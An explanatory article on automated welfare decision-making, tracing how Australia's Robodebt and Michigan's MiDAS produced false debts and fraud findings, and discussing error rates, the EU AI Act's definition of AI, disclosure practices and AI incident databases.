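# Simple rules and machine learning in government automation failures

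## How government decisions are automated

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems for all or part of an administrative decision, such as whether a person qualifies for a benefit, how much the state pays, or whether the person must repay some of it. The practice is older than artificial intelligence and does not depend on it, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, uses the term for everything from programs that calculate payments by a statutory formula to machine-learning tools that make predictions. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reports the Attorney-General's Department's view that most Australian federal systems are at the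 simple end of that range. The Commissioner counted 64 federal statutes that permit decisions by computer. One of the earliest such provisions, from 2001, covers social security and extends to any decision an official could make under that law.

One of the best-known failures of automated government is the Australian welfare scheme that the public came to call Robodebt. It averaged welfare recipients' tax records over the year, compared them with the earnings recipients had declared, and demanded repayment from those who could not rebut the difference, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The New Daily's *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman* (2023) reports that the scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and unlawfully took more than 750 million Australian dollars from 380,000 people.

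Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and assess penalties, in many cases without staff involvement. The agency later had to review roughly 50,000 of these cases, involving about 40,000 people, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

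### One claim, from intake to appeal

Ruth, a hypothetical claimant, earns $1,040 a week at a café for the first five weeks of a thirteen-week quarter. The café then closes, and she claims unemployment benefit of $300 a week for the remaining eight weeks. She truthfully reports that she has no earnings in those weeks, so she owes the agency nothing.

At intake, the first stage, Ruth fills in a form. Software can reject the form if it is incomplete, calculate a provisional payment and answer her questions. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency has offered a chatbot to answer claimants' questions since July 2025, according to its *UIA launches chatbot that leverages AI to provide key information* (2025).

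Next the agency compares Ruth's claim with records that other bodies hold on her. This is called data matching, and it produces a list of discrepancies. The café has reported wages of $5,200 for the quarter, while Ruth has declared none. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS had a cross-checking function that alerted the agency to income reports of this sort. A discrepancy can arise because a claimant hid her wages or an employer made a mistake. Ruth's arose only because the wage report covers the whole quarter, while her declaration covers the eight weeks of her claim.

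An agency rarely has the staff to look into every discrepancy, so it chooses some to check. Software can sort the discrepancies, apply a cut-off, or pass them all on.

At the decision stage, a person or a program decides whether Ruth received too much and how much she must repay. According to the Ombudsman's guide, software can show the official the relevant law, prepare a summary or a preliminary assessment, recommend an outcome, or make the decision. In auto-adjudication, the agency issues a binding decision that no person has examined. Australian law still requires a person to be accountable for that decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025) says that a statute permitting automated decisions must nominate an official, usually a minister or the head of the agency, and that the law treats this official as having made the computer's decision, even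 if the official never saw the file.

Statutes often leave room for judgement, by saying that an official "may" do something or by setting a standard such as the public interest. Decisions of this kind are poorly suited to automation, and the guide tells agencies to take legal advice before automating them. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* reports that in August 2025 the Ombudsman published an investigation into automatic decisions that had cancelled jobseekers' income support without considering their circumstances.

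At the notice step, the agency tells Ruth what it suspects or has decided, and at the recovery step it takes the money back. Both steps are easy to automate. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described a sequence in MiDAS of automatic flags, questionnaires and determinations. In the court's description, money was collected by seizing tax refunds and garnishing wages, which means taking money from a worker's pay before she receives it. According to the case summary in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a claimant's failure to return the questionnaire led to a finding of fraud.

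Software plays its smallest part in the appeal, where an internal reviewer or a tribunal looks at the decision again. But both the reviewer and Ruth need to know how the agency reached its figure. In its guide, the Ombudsman therefore asks agencies to be able to explain an automated decision to the person concerned and to a court or tribunal. If they cannot, Ruth still has a right of appeal but very little recourse, meaning the practical ability to learn of a decision, contest it and have it corrected.

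### Selecting a case and deciding it

The same software can select cases for an official to check or decide them itself, and this difference matters more than almost anything else about the design. If a program wrongly selects Ruth for a check, an official spends half an hour on her file, sees when the café closed and drops the matter. If the program wrongly decides her case, she has a debt and perhaps a record of fraud, and she has to get the mistake corrected. An agency can therefore tolerate many more mistakes in selection than in decisions.

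An agency may formally be only selecting cases when in practice it is deciding them. Robodebt formally began by inviting the recipient to explain a discrepancy, but if the recipient could not rebut the inference drawn from it, the inferred amount became a debt. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the Royal Commission into the scheme, which found "no meaningful human intervention" in how it calculated and notified debts during its online phase.

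In August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically. The computer still flagged cases, but trained staff made the determinations. Staff involvement did not guarantee a sound result. Of the earlier cases with some staff involvement that the agency had re-examined by May 2017, it reversed 47.5%.

### Four kinds of system, one question

Government agencies use four broad kinds of system. They are easiest to compare when each is used to check the same thing, whether the agency has paid Ruth too much.

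A rule engine applies conditions and formulas that people have written, and it gives the same output for the same input. Suppose the rule spreads reported wages evenly over the quarter, a shortcut called income averaging. The café's $5,200 becomes $400 in each of the thirteen weeks. If $400 a week is enough to cancel Ruth's benefit, the program outputs a debt of eight times $300, or $2,400. A rule that used her actual weekly wages would have produced no debt. The software runs equally well with either rule, but the averaging rule will produce the same kind of false debt for everyone whose job ended partway through a quarter. Such a repeated mistake is called a correlated error, and it lasts until a person rewrites the rule. Elea Wurth, the Deloitte partner who did a technical study of Robodebt for the Royal Commission, called that system "extremely rigid" for this reason.

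Rule engines also handle only the situations their programmers foresaw. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) explained to auditors that during the pandemic, the state could use MiDAS to adjudicate fraud for only a short list of issues on claims under the CARES Act, the 2020 federal relief law, because nobody had programmed the system for the others.

A scorecard adds up points for facts about a case. Ruth might receive 40 points for a wage discrepancy above $1,000 and 20 for a job that ended during the quarter, for a total of 60, which is over a cut-off of 50. Experts may have set the points, or statisticians may have estimated them from data, but either way an official can see how the total was reached. The score doesn't establish whether Ruth owes money or how much, so the agency still has to find out what she earned and when.

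To build a learned model, developers take past claims, each with a label for whether it turned out to be an overpayment, and fit a model that reproduces the labels as well as possible. Nobody writes the weights or conditions by hand. Murray and colleagues describe such models as "learned" by statistical inference, and add that they tend to be less predictable than hand-written rules and to inherit biases in their data. Given Ruth's details, the model might output a probability of 0.3, which estimates how often claims resembling hers were labelled "overpaid". That can be a good reason to look at her payslips, but it doesn't show what she was paid in any particular week.

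A language model is also a learned model, trained on large amounts of text, and it takes in and produces ordinary language. An official could give it Ruth's claim, the wage report and the café's letter of dismissal, and it might return a paragraph noting that her job ended before her claim began, so no overpayment occurred. None of the other three systems could have used the letter unless someone had first entered its contents as data fields. But the model might also return an equally fluent paragraph with the wrong date, and a second run on the same documents might produce a different answer. Jie Lu, a professor, told the Australian parliamentary inquiry that generative AI can produce different content from the same input, unlike other machine-learning models, which give consistent outputs for consistent inputs.

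Agencies can also combine these systems. A learned model may pick out Ruth's claim, and a rule engine may then calculate what she owes. A mistake in the rule would make that amount wrong, however good the model is.

### What a 93% error rate counts

Press reports often say that MiDAS had an error rate of 93%. A hypothetical example, in which a system checks 10,000 claims for fraud, helps explain what this figure means.

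| | System finds fraud | System finds no fraud | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent claims | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Honest claims | 930 | 8,970 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all claims that are fraudulent, which is 1% (100 out of 10,000). Precision is the share of the system's findings that are right, which is 7% (70 out of 1,000), so 93% of its findings are wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of honest claimants whom the system wrongly finds against, which is about 9.4% (930 out of 9,900). The system also missed 30 frauds, so it misjudged 960 claims in all, or 9.6% of the total.

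So a system can be wrong in 93% of its accusations and still classify 90% of claims correctly. The 90% figure is close to useless as a measure of quality, since a program that cleared everybody would classify about 99% of these claims correctly.

Precision is low in this example largely because fraud is rare. If *b* is the base rate of fraud, *s* the share of frauds that the system catches and *f* the false-positive rate, precision equals *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). With *b* at 1%, *s* at 70% and *f* at 9.4%, precision is 7%. The same system would reach about 65% in a population where 20% of claims are fraudulent. In the 1% population, halving the false-positive rate raises precision only to 13%. When fraud is rare, most accusations will be false unless the system almost never flags honest people.

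The Michigan figure is of the same type as the 93% in the table. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud and that a state review of some of those cases found it wrong 93% of the time. The 93% is a share of the fraud findings that the state had reviewed. It is not an error rate for all claims, because it excludes those that MiDAS never flagged, and it may not hold for the flagged cases that the state had yet to review. Later summaries tend to omit the denominator. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, writes that "the system's error rate reached 93%", and Government Technology's headline *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* can be misread in the same way. The figure is still just as damning, because precision is the measure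 that matters to a person whom the system accuses.

### Warnings about AI from systems without it

Many people know Robodebt and MiDAS as AI disasters. *Machine Learning Fail Leads to a Pair of Landmark Cases in Michigan* (The Law Blogger, 2023) calls MiDAS a machine learning tool, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, includes it. *Robodebt not only broke the laws of the land*, an article on the website of Australia's University of Wollongong, refers to the "artificial intelligence (AI) algorithm" behind Robodebt.

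Robodebt and MiDAS, the two standard warnings about AI, involved little or no machine learning, according to the accounts cited here. Wurth's review found no artificial intelligence in Robodebt, only a "relatively basic" automation that could not learn from its mistakes. According to the Michigan litigation, MiDAS used logic trees, which are chains of conditions that people set in advance. How much of this legally counts as AI depends on the statute. Lazarus (2023) writes in *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* that Robodebt was not an AI system but is a cautionary tale for a future with more AI.

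Whether that position is reasonable depends on three questions. One is how much of the harm can be attributed to AI, or even to software. In a statement from the Centre for Augmented Reasoning (2023) in Adelaide, its director, Anton van den Hengel, argued that automation magnified the effect of human decisions in Robodebt, but that they were still human decisions.

Wurth remarked that Robodebt could not learn, but a system that could learn would not necessarily have spared people like Ruth. Murray and colleagues trace the scheme's illegality to income averaging and to its disregard for procedural fairness. A more accurate estimate of Ruth's wages would still be an estimate, and she would still need a fair chance to dispute it.

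It remains unclear which lessons from rule engines hold for more capable systems. Murray and colleagues think that Robodebt's simplicity made its harms entirely predictable from the outset, and the harms of a learned model are harder to predict. Michigan officials already face this question. The state's food-aid programme now uses a case reader built on Google's Vertex AI, a platform for generative AI and machine learning. Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) discusses that decision alongside the state's experience with MiDAS.

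## Which government systems count as AI

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers only software that meets the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). Such a system runs on a machine, has some autonomy and may keep adapting after its release. Whether its objectives are stated or implied, it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". An output might be a decision, a recommendation, a prediction or a piece of text, and it must be able to affect the physical or virtual world.

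Most of these elements exclude almost no software. All software runs on a machine, and the word "may" makes adaptation optional. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025, reference C(2025) 5053) treat a program as autonomous enough if a clerk types in a claim and it produces a result on its own. Inference is therefore what separates AI from other software. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons" (human beings).

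The Act never applied to Robodebt or MiDAS, which ran outside Europe before it existed, but both are useful test cases.

### The test of inference

Steve Gray, who directed an unemployment law clinic at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public (2015) that when a claimant's answers differed from an employer's, MiDAS treated the claimant as the only one who could have committed fraud. If a person programmed that rule, MiDAS did not infer fraud in the Commission's sense, though it did in the everyday sense.

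Under the Commission's test, whether a system counts as AI depends mostly on how developers build it. Machine learning counts as an AI technique, and so do "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which draw conclusions from knowledge that experts have encoded. The Commission's examples of AI include two that matter to benefit agencies. These are language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and fraud detectors trained on labelled transactions.

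Knowledge-based systems are harder to classify. In paragraph 39 the Commission counts expert systems as AI, even though people write their rules. Unlike an ordinary rule engine, an expert system has an inference engine, a general-purpose reasoning program that works out which rules to combine. Take Ruth, the hypothetical claimant whose café closed five weeks into the quarter. Suppose an agency stores three rules: a dismissal letter ends a job, wages belong to the weeks of the job, and wages from before a claim do not reduce the benefit. Given the letter and the wage report, an inference engine could chain the three rules and conclude that Ruth owes nothing, although nobody wrote a rule for her situation. A conventional program would check its conditions in the order its programmer fixed.

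The difference is real but a matter of degree. The operations the Commission associates with expert systems include "sorting, searching, matching, chaining", and many ordinary benefit programs sort and match. Its examples don't settle the matter either, because it classes early medical diagnosis systems as AI in paragraph 39 but refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" in paragraph 55.

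### The exclusions and the case against them

From paragraph 40 on, the Commission describes software that falls outside the definition. Basic data processing follows instructions that people fixed in advance, as when a database finds every customer who bought a product last month. Classical heuristics are rules of thumb, like the formulas an old-fashioned chess program uses to rate a position. Simple prediction covers estimates that a basic statistical rule could match, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Robodebt's income averaging worked much the same way.

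The exclusion for mathematical optimisation is the hardest to follow. Optimisation means searching for the values that make some quantity as large or small as possible. In paragraph 42 the Commission excludes systems that improve optimisation, or that speed up or approximate established methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Both methods use past cases to estimate how much weight each fact about a case should carry. The Commission reasons that these models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and it treats many years of established use as a sign of this.

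The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human-rights organisation, objected to the guidelines when the Commission first published them in February 2025. According to ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Commission's reasoning contradicts recital 12, under which a capacity to infer is what takes a system beyond basic data processing. ICCL also thinks it bizarre to judge a system by how long people have used it, and no better to exclude one because of its performance. It reads the exclusion of regression as covering only software that makes optimisation run better. In paragraph 45, the Commission contrasts that kind of tuning with adjustments to a system's "decision making models". In ICCL's view, a regression that helps decide who receives public assistance would therefore still be AI.

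The version that the Commission adopted in July 2025 keeps the wording that ICCL criticized. ICCL is right about recital 12, because the Commission cannot make inference the test and then exclude systems that, by its own account, can infer. The Commission did have a reason to want some exclusion, since critics had complained that the first draft of the Act, which listed general statistical methods as AI, would have covered a lot of conventional software (Poretschkin 2026, *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*). But the age of a technique is a poor threshold, since an agency can do as much damage with an old method as with a new one. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively.

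### The French benefit score

Whether regression counts as AI matters in France, where the national family-benefit fund, CNAF, uses a logistic regression to give recipient households a risk score between 0 and 1. The fund uses high scores to help choose which households to check. An official then looks at each chosen case, so the score does not decide the outcome.

Logistic regression adds up points like a scorecard, then converts the total into a probability. Suppose a model starts at −3, adds 1.5 if a claimant's job ended during the quarter, and adds 1 if her declared wages differ from her employer's report. Both apply to Ruth, so her total is −0.5, which the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) converts to a probability of about 0.38. Statisticians choose the form of the formula, and a computer finds the three numbers that best fit the results of past checks. If an expert had picked the same numbers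 by hand, Ruth would get the same score, but the system would fall outside the Act because people had defined its rules.

Poretschkin sorts systems by how much of their logic comes from data. At level 0, people write all of the logic. At level 1, people choose the form of the formula and an algorithm sets the numbers in it from data, as in plain logistic regression. At level 2, the algorithm also uses data to choose among options people have listed, for example which of fifty facts to include. At level 3, the algorithm builds the structure itself from data, as in a decision tree, where it works out which questions to ask and in what order. Level 4 covers models that also learn how to represent their input, such as language models. Poretschkin concludes that level 0 is outside the Act and that levels 3 and 4 meet its test of inference, but that the law is unclear about levels 1 and 2.

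To test the scheme, Poretschkin built two credit scorecards from the same public data on 150,000 borrowers. For one, a decision tree divided facts such as monthly income into bands, and software picked which facts to include. For the other, people chose the bands and the facts by hand, guided by statistics. Both scorecards used logistic regression to set the final weights. The semi-automated scorecard reached level 3 and the manual one stayed at level 1, but they give nearly the same results. A borrower who has once been 30 to 59 days late with a payment loses 13 points on one and 14 on the other. The scorecards score 0.852 and 0.850 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks defaulters as riskier than other borrowers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

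Nobody can classify the French score from its final formula alone. If CNAF's statisticians chose the facts and drew the bands by hand, it is at level 1 and perhaps outside the Act. If software chose the facts, it is at level 2, and if a decision tree drew the bands, it is at level 3 and inside the Act. The level can drop again if an expert replaces the tree's bands with new ones, because this removes the inference, according to Poretschkin.

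### Six systems under the Act

The table applies the test to six systems. Neither Robodebt's averaging nor MiDAS's cross-checking needs a model fitted to data. A gradient-boosted model is fitted to data by adding many small decision trees one at a time, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it.

| System | Where its logic comes from | Poretschkin's level | AI under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
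| Robodebt | People wrote the averaging formula | 0 | No |
| MiDAS | People set the conditions for a fraud finding | 0 | Probably not, unless its logic trees amount to an expert system |
| Hand-weighted scorecard | Experts chose the facts and the points | 0 | No |
| French family-benefit score | People chose the form of the formula, data set the weights | 1, 2 or 3, depending on how CNAF built it | Disputed |
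| Gradient-boosted fraud model | Data built the trees | 3 | Yes |
| Language model | Data shaped the model and its representation of text | 4 | Yes |

Poretschkin's levels measure only learning from data, so they cannot be used to determine whether MiDAS was an expert system. The Commission warns that no exhaustive list of AI systems is possible.

A "yes" in the last column brings few duties by itself. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to have no obligations under the Act, which places its heaviest requirements on high-risk uses. Those uses include evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public assistance, so a model that helps decide benefit claims may count as high-risk.

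### What agencies disclose

A definition of AI also affects what the public hears about. Under a policy from August 2024, most Australian federal agencies must publish a statement on how they use AI. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) collected these statements in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*. They began with 194 bodies in the official directory and removed the exempt defence and intelligence bodies, which left 174. One of these dropped out in a restructuring. In November 2025 they searched the remaining bodies' websites, accepting only documents with a title such as "AI Transparency Statement". They found statements for 101 bodies and none for the other 72.

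The researchers then labelled all 2,923 sentences by topic. Every statement mentions compliance with regulations, but only 41 of the 101 define AI. Agencies commonly rely on the definition of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, which also requires inference, and they use it to exclude rule engines. The tax office says that it does not consider rules-based analytics to be AI. Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, says that it does not use AI to process claims. Its predecessor could truthfully have said the same while running Robodebt. Services Australia adds that people make the final decisions, but Pan and colleagues found that such statements generally lack detail on how staff review cases or how often they intervene.

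Pan and colleagues also see a gap for rules that an agency derives from data and then freezes. Suppose an agency fits a decision tree to past overpayments, and the tree picks out renters who changed jobs twice in a quarter. A programmer copies this into the payment system as a fixed condition. The condition looks like any rule an official might have written, so the agency can leave it out of its statement, even though it keeps any bias in the old cases. Pan and colleagues infer this gap from the definition and do not report a case of it. The European guidelines would probably cover such a rule, because the Commission also looks at how developers built the system.

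Algorithm registers, which are public databases of the algorithms that authorities use, have a similar problem. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) warn in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* that a register based on the AI Act's definition could omit scoring and eligibility systems that run on written rules, even if those systems carry substantial risks. Lorenz's 2025 proposal for a German national register adopts the definition anyway, for legal certainty and easier comparison.

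A broader definition of AI would help only if authorities registered their systems. Amsterdam and Helsinki, which opened the first city registers in 2020, left out sensitive uses such as welfare fraud detection, according to research by Cath and Jansen that Peljto and colleagues cite. They also cite Nieuwenhuizen's finding that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing.

### What incident catalogues count

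Catalogues of AI harm use a different boundary for what counts as AI. The AI Incident Database lists MiDAS as Incident 373 and Robodebt as *Incident 57*. Analysts who classified the Robodebt entry under a scheme from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the system "does not meet the CSET definition for AI" and probably ran on rules. An automated classification on the same page lists AI as the main cause of the harm. Another set of labels wrongly places the system outside the public sector.

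The MiDAS entry also lists AI as the main cause, with no note about definitions. Its summary gives an error rate of 85% but not what it is a percentage of. A Guardian report in the same entry, *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016), gives the commonly cited 93%, which comes from the state's review of 22,427 fraud findings.

The AI Incident Database's editors deliberately include a wide range of systems. They explain in *Defining an "AI Incident"* that no clear line separates algorithms from intelligence, so they accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules. Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out the latest version in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. An editor must be able to identify a specific event, an AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. The guide defines AI as machine capabilities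 that people commonly associate with human intelligence, including classification and reasoning, and the system around them may include rules, databases and staff. To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system.

MiDAS arguably meets these criteria, since it classified people as fraudsters and produced thousands of accusations. Robodebt fits them less well. The department could hardly have sent so many notices without the software, but the software did arithmetic. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to record an event merely because an organisation calls its program AI.

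Any count of AI harms depends on these choices and on what is treated as a single incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents, but an incident can be of any size. Robodebt is one incident, although 700,000 people received notices for a total of 2 billion Australian dollars, according to the Australian National University. An entry in the OECD's own monitor, *Deloitte Refunds Australia After AI-Generated Report Errors* (2025), concerns a report by the consultancy Deloitte on Australian welfare compliance, in which a language model had invented citations. Deloitte refunded part of its fee. Press interest also affects the count, because the monitor draws on news articles, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

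Dividing a count of incidents by the number of AI systems that governments disclose gives a meaningless rate. The incident count includes Robodebt and MiDAS, but agencies leave similar rule engines out of their disclosures. This mismatch makes AI look more harmful than it is, although unreported incidents lower the rate.

### Duties by technique or by effect

Lawmakers can attach duties to the technique a system uses or to the effect of its decision on a person. The AI Act uses both criteria, but technique comes first, so software that doesn't meet the Act's inference test is not covered even if it cuts off someone's income. One argument for this order is that learned models need duties that make no sense for written rules. For example, an agency can't check an averaging formula for biased training data, because the formula has no training data. A narrow definition also means that agencies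 don't have to assess every spreadsheet.

The argument for classifying systems by their effect is that a false debt of $2,400 costs Ruth the same whether a person or an algorithm chose the formula, and she needs notice, an explanation and an appeal either way. A test based on technique also gives agencies a reason to choose, or describe, their systems so that they stay outside the law. A legislature could use both tests, attaching duties about training data to learned models and duties about notice and appeal to every automated decision.

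The EU already has a rule that applies to automated decisions based on their effect, whatever technique is used. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. An automatic fraud finding like those made by MiDAS would fall under the article.

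The word "solely" weakens Article 22. The article may not apply to the French score, because an official examines the households the score selects. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. Michigan's experience suggests that human involvement is a poor reason to withdraw protection, since the state reversed nearly half of the re-examined fraud findings in which staff had played some part.

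Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, avoids both gaps. It covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, and it names rule-based systems and regression alongside machine learning. The duties increase with the decision's impact, which is rated on four levels. The directive would cover all six systems in the table if a department introduced them today to decide benefit claims or make related assessments. The drawback is that departments have to assess many simple programs, though the duties are light where the impact is small.

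In Australia, the Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in 2023, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024. A narrower change takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations under the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, will then have to say in their privacy policies if they use personal information in computer programs that make, or substantially contribute to, decisions with a significant effect on people. The term "computer program" covers both rule engines like Robodebt's and language models.

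## Turning benefit law into software rules

Several documents usually stand between a statute and the code that applies it. A legislature passes the statute, and a minister or an agency adds amounts and procedures by regulation. The agency then writes a policy manual for its staff. Analysts turn parts of the manual into a specification, which lists what the software must do, and programmers write code to match. Programmers can do this without reading the statute, so if an earlier document omits a condition, the program will probably omit it too.

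### What drops out on the way

Regulation often removes discretion. A statute may promise disabled people the home care they need, and a regulation may then define need by a formula. Arkansas did something like this in 2016, when it stopped relying on nurses' judgement to set a person's weekly hours of care and began using a program that set them from the answers to a questionnaire (Lecher, 2018, *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*). Robodebt had no equivalent step, because Australia's Social Security Act 1991 itself contains the rules for calculating payments.

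In Robodebt, the policy manual shifted the burden of proof to the recipient. Under the Act, a payment is a debt "if, and only if" a provision makes it one, and the provision the government relied on requires that the person was not entitled to the money. Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019) quotes this wording and was filed for Deanna Amato, a former student who challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), from the same case, describes the manual in force in early 2018. If a person had not responded to the department's letter, a compliance officer searched their file for an explanation and tried twice to phone them. If this produced nothing, the officer treated averaged tax data as accurate enough to establish a debt. The officer could not use the earnings the person had originally reported without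 verifying them in a conversation with that person, even though those reports covered the right fortnights.

The manual also dropped a condition on penalties. The Act allowed a penalty if the debt arose because someone had failed to provide legally required information, or had knowingly or recklessly given false information. Under the manual, officers added a penalty whenever the person had not supplied details of their employment income.

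A specification has to define every legal term using data that the agency holds, and this step can change definitions and time periods. Under the Act, a person's income for a fortnight is what they earn, derive or receive in that fortnight. The tax office held records of what each employer had paid over a period the employer chose, which could be the whole financial year. The specification treated these payments as the income defined in the Act, so the calculation no longer used the person's actual income in each fortnight.

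Exceptions are the part of a law most easily lost in code, because a programmer has no reason to write one that the specification omits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that when the welfare agency means to exclude a group from a compliance exercise, it should normally include the mechanism in the technical specification. Robodebt's code also had ordinary bugs. According to the Commission's overview, which a law blog reproduces in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the system sometimes deleted income people had declared, counted earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name, and mishandled certain allowances.

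Testers can find bugs like these by comparing software with its specification, but they would not have flagged the averaging, because the software averaged incomes as its designers intended.

### Averaging a year's income

Owen, a hypothetical worker, earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year and claims no benefits. He then loses his job and spends the other 13 fortnights on a benefit of $530 a fortnight. Under a simplified income test, he may earn $104 a fortnight before his benefit is affected (the free area), and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents (the taper). He earns nothing while on the benefit, so he is entitled to all of it.

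The tax office has only Owen's total income for the year, $26,000. Dividing it by 26 gives $1,000 a fortnight, which is $896 above the free area. Half of $896 is $448, so Owen's entitlement appears to be only $82. The department paid him $530 and concludes that it overpaid him by $448 in each of 13 fortnights. This produces an entirely false debt of $5,824.

The size and direction of the error depend on the shape of the entitlement rule. If *y* is income in a fortnight, the entitlement is

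E(*y*) = max(0, min(530, 530 − 0.5(*y* − 104))).

The benefit stays at $530 until fortnightly income reaches $104, then falls in a straight line to zero at $1,164 and remains there. Owen's wages of $2,000 were well above that, where extra income makes no difference because there is no benefit left to lose. Averaging moves part of those wages into fortnights where extra income reduces his benefit. Near the $104 free area, the error favours the claimant. A claimant who earns nothing in one fortnight cannot carry the unused $104 into the next, but averaging in effect lets him do so.

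The table shows four claimants, each of whom received the full $530 and declared no earnings while on the benefit.

| Actual earnings | True overpayment | Debt by averaging |
|---|---:|---:|
| $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights before the benefit, nothing during 13 fortnights on it | $0 | $5,824 |
| Nothing for 13 fortnights before the benefit, $2,000 a fortnight during 13 fortnights on it | $6,890 | $5,824 |
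| On the benefit all year, earning $208 every second fortnight | $676 | $0 |
| On the benefit all year, earning $400 and $800 in alternate fortnights | $6,448 | $6,448 |

Averaging gives the right total in the last row only because the claimant's income always stays within the sloping part of the rule. The first two rows are more troubling because the calculation gives the same debt to Owen, who was honest and owes nothing, and to the second claimant, who concealed $26,000 in wages. No formula could distinguish them using only the annual total, because it doesn't show when the income was earned.

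Few claimants had incomes steady enough for averaging to work. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed departmental data for the Royal Commission and summarised the results in The Conversation. Among recipients with earnings, income was stable over a financial year for under 3% of those on youth payments, around 5% of those on unemployment benefit or the student payment Austudy, and 5% to 10% of those on parenting payments. More than 80% of those whose income varied were at times over $200 a fortnight above or below their average. Governments had encouraged this variation by amending the law more than 20 times since 1980 to promote part-time and casual work.

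### What averaging replaced

The department used the averaged figure instead of finding out what a person actually earned each fortnight. In earlier years, a discrepancy with the tax records only led to a review, in which an officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. The department reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve large overpayments. It used averaging in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the result matched their earnings.

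Robodebt covered hundreds of thousands of discrepancies, and checking them all by hand would have cost too much to preserve the planned savings. Officials presented averaging as a fallback for people who gave no better information, but in practice it became the norm. According to the Commission's overview, 99,404 recipients, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system by 27 January 2017, had debts based on averaging. In *Debt by design*, Whiteford (2021) writes that nearly 70% of debts across the scheme relied wholly or partly on averaging.

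Some of these people had answered the department's letter by logging on and correctly confirming the employer's name and the annual amount. Nobody warned them that the system would then spread that amount over the whole period.

Amato's case shows how wrong the result could be. She worked full-time at a café in the second half of 2011, then cut back her hours to study, and became eligible for Austudy in March 2012. She reported her earnings each fortnight, and the department paid her $2,882.20. Five years later, it obtained tax office data showing that she had earned $24,811 from the café in the 2011–12 financial year. The department divided this by the year's 366 days to get $67.79 a day, then multiplied by 14 to get $949.05 a fortnight. It replaced her reported earnings for each fortnight with this amount, calculated a debt of $2,924.28, and added a penalty of $291.10.

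The debt was larger than the total she had received. The officer had included a fortnight for which the department had never paid her. When Amato queried the debt in 2019, a colleague corrected that mistake but kept the averaging, which still left $2,504.42. The department used its legal powers to ask her former employer, a café, for pay records only after she sued. It wrote on 9 July 2019 and had an answer on 16 July. A new calculation showed that the department had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $482.83 and $3.81 in two others, so on balance the government had owed her about $485.

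### Why the debts were unlawful

The government conceded the case shortly before the hearing, and on 27 November 2019 the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to. The Canberra Times' *irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* quotes the orders as stating that there was "no probative material" to support the assumption that Amato had earned the same amount every fortnight. ACS's *court finds robodebt unlawful* quotes the conclusion that the finding that she owed a debt was therefore "irrational, in the requisite legal sense". A decision is irrational in this sense if the decision-maker had no evidence that could logically support it. An averaged debt would have been invalid for the same reason even if the amount was correct.

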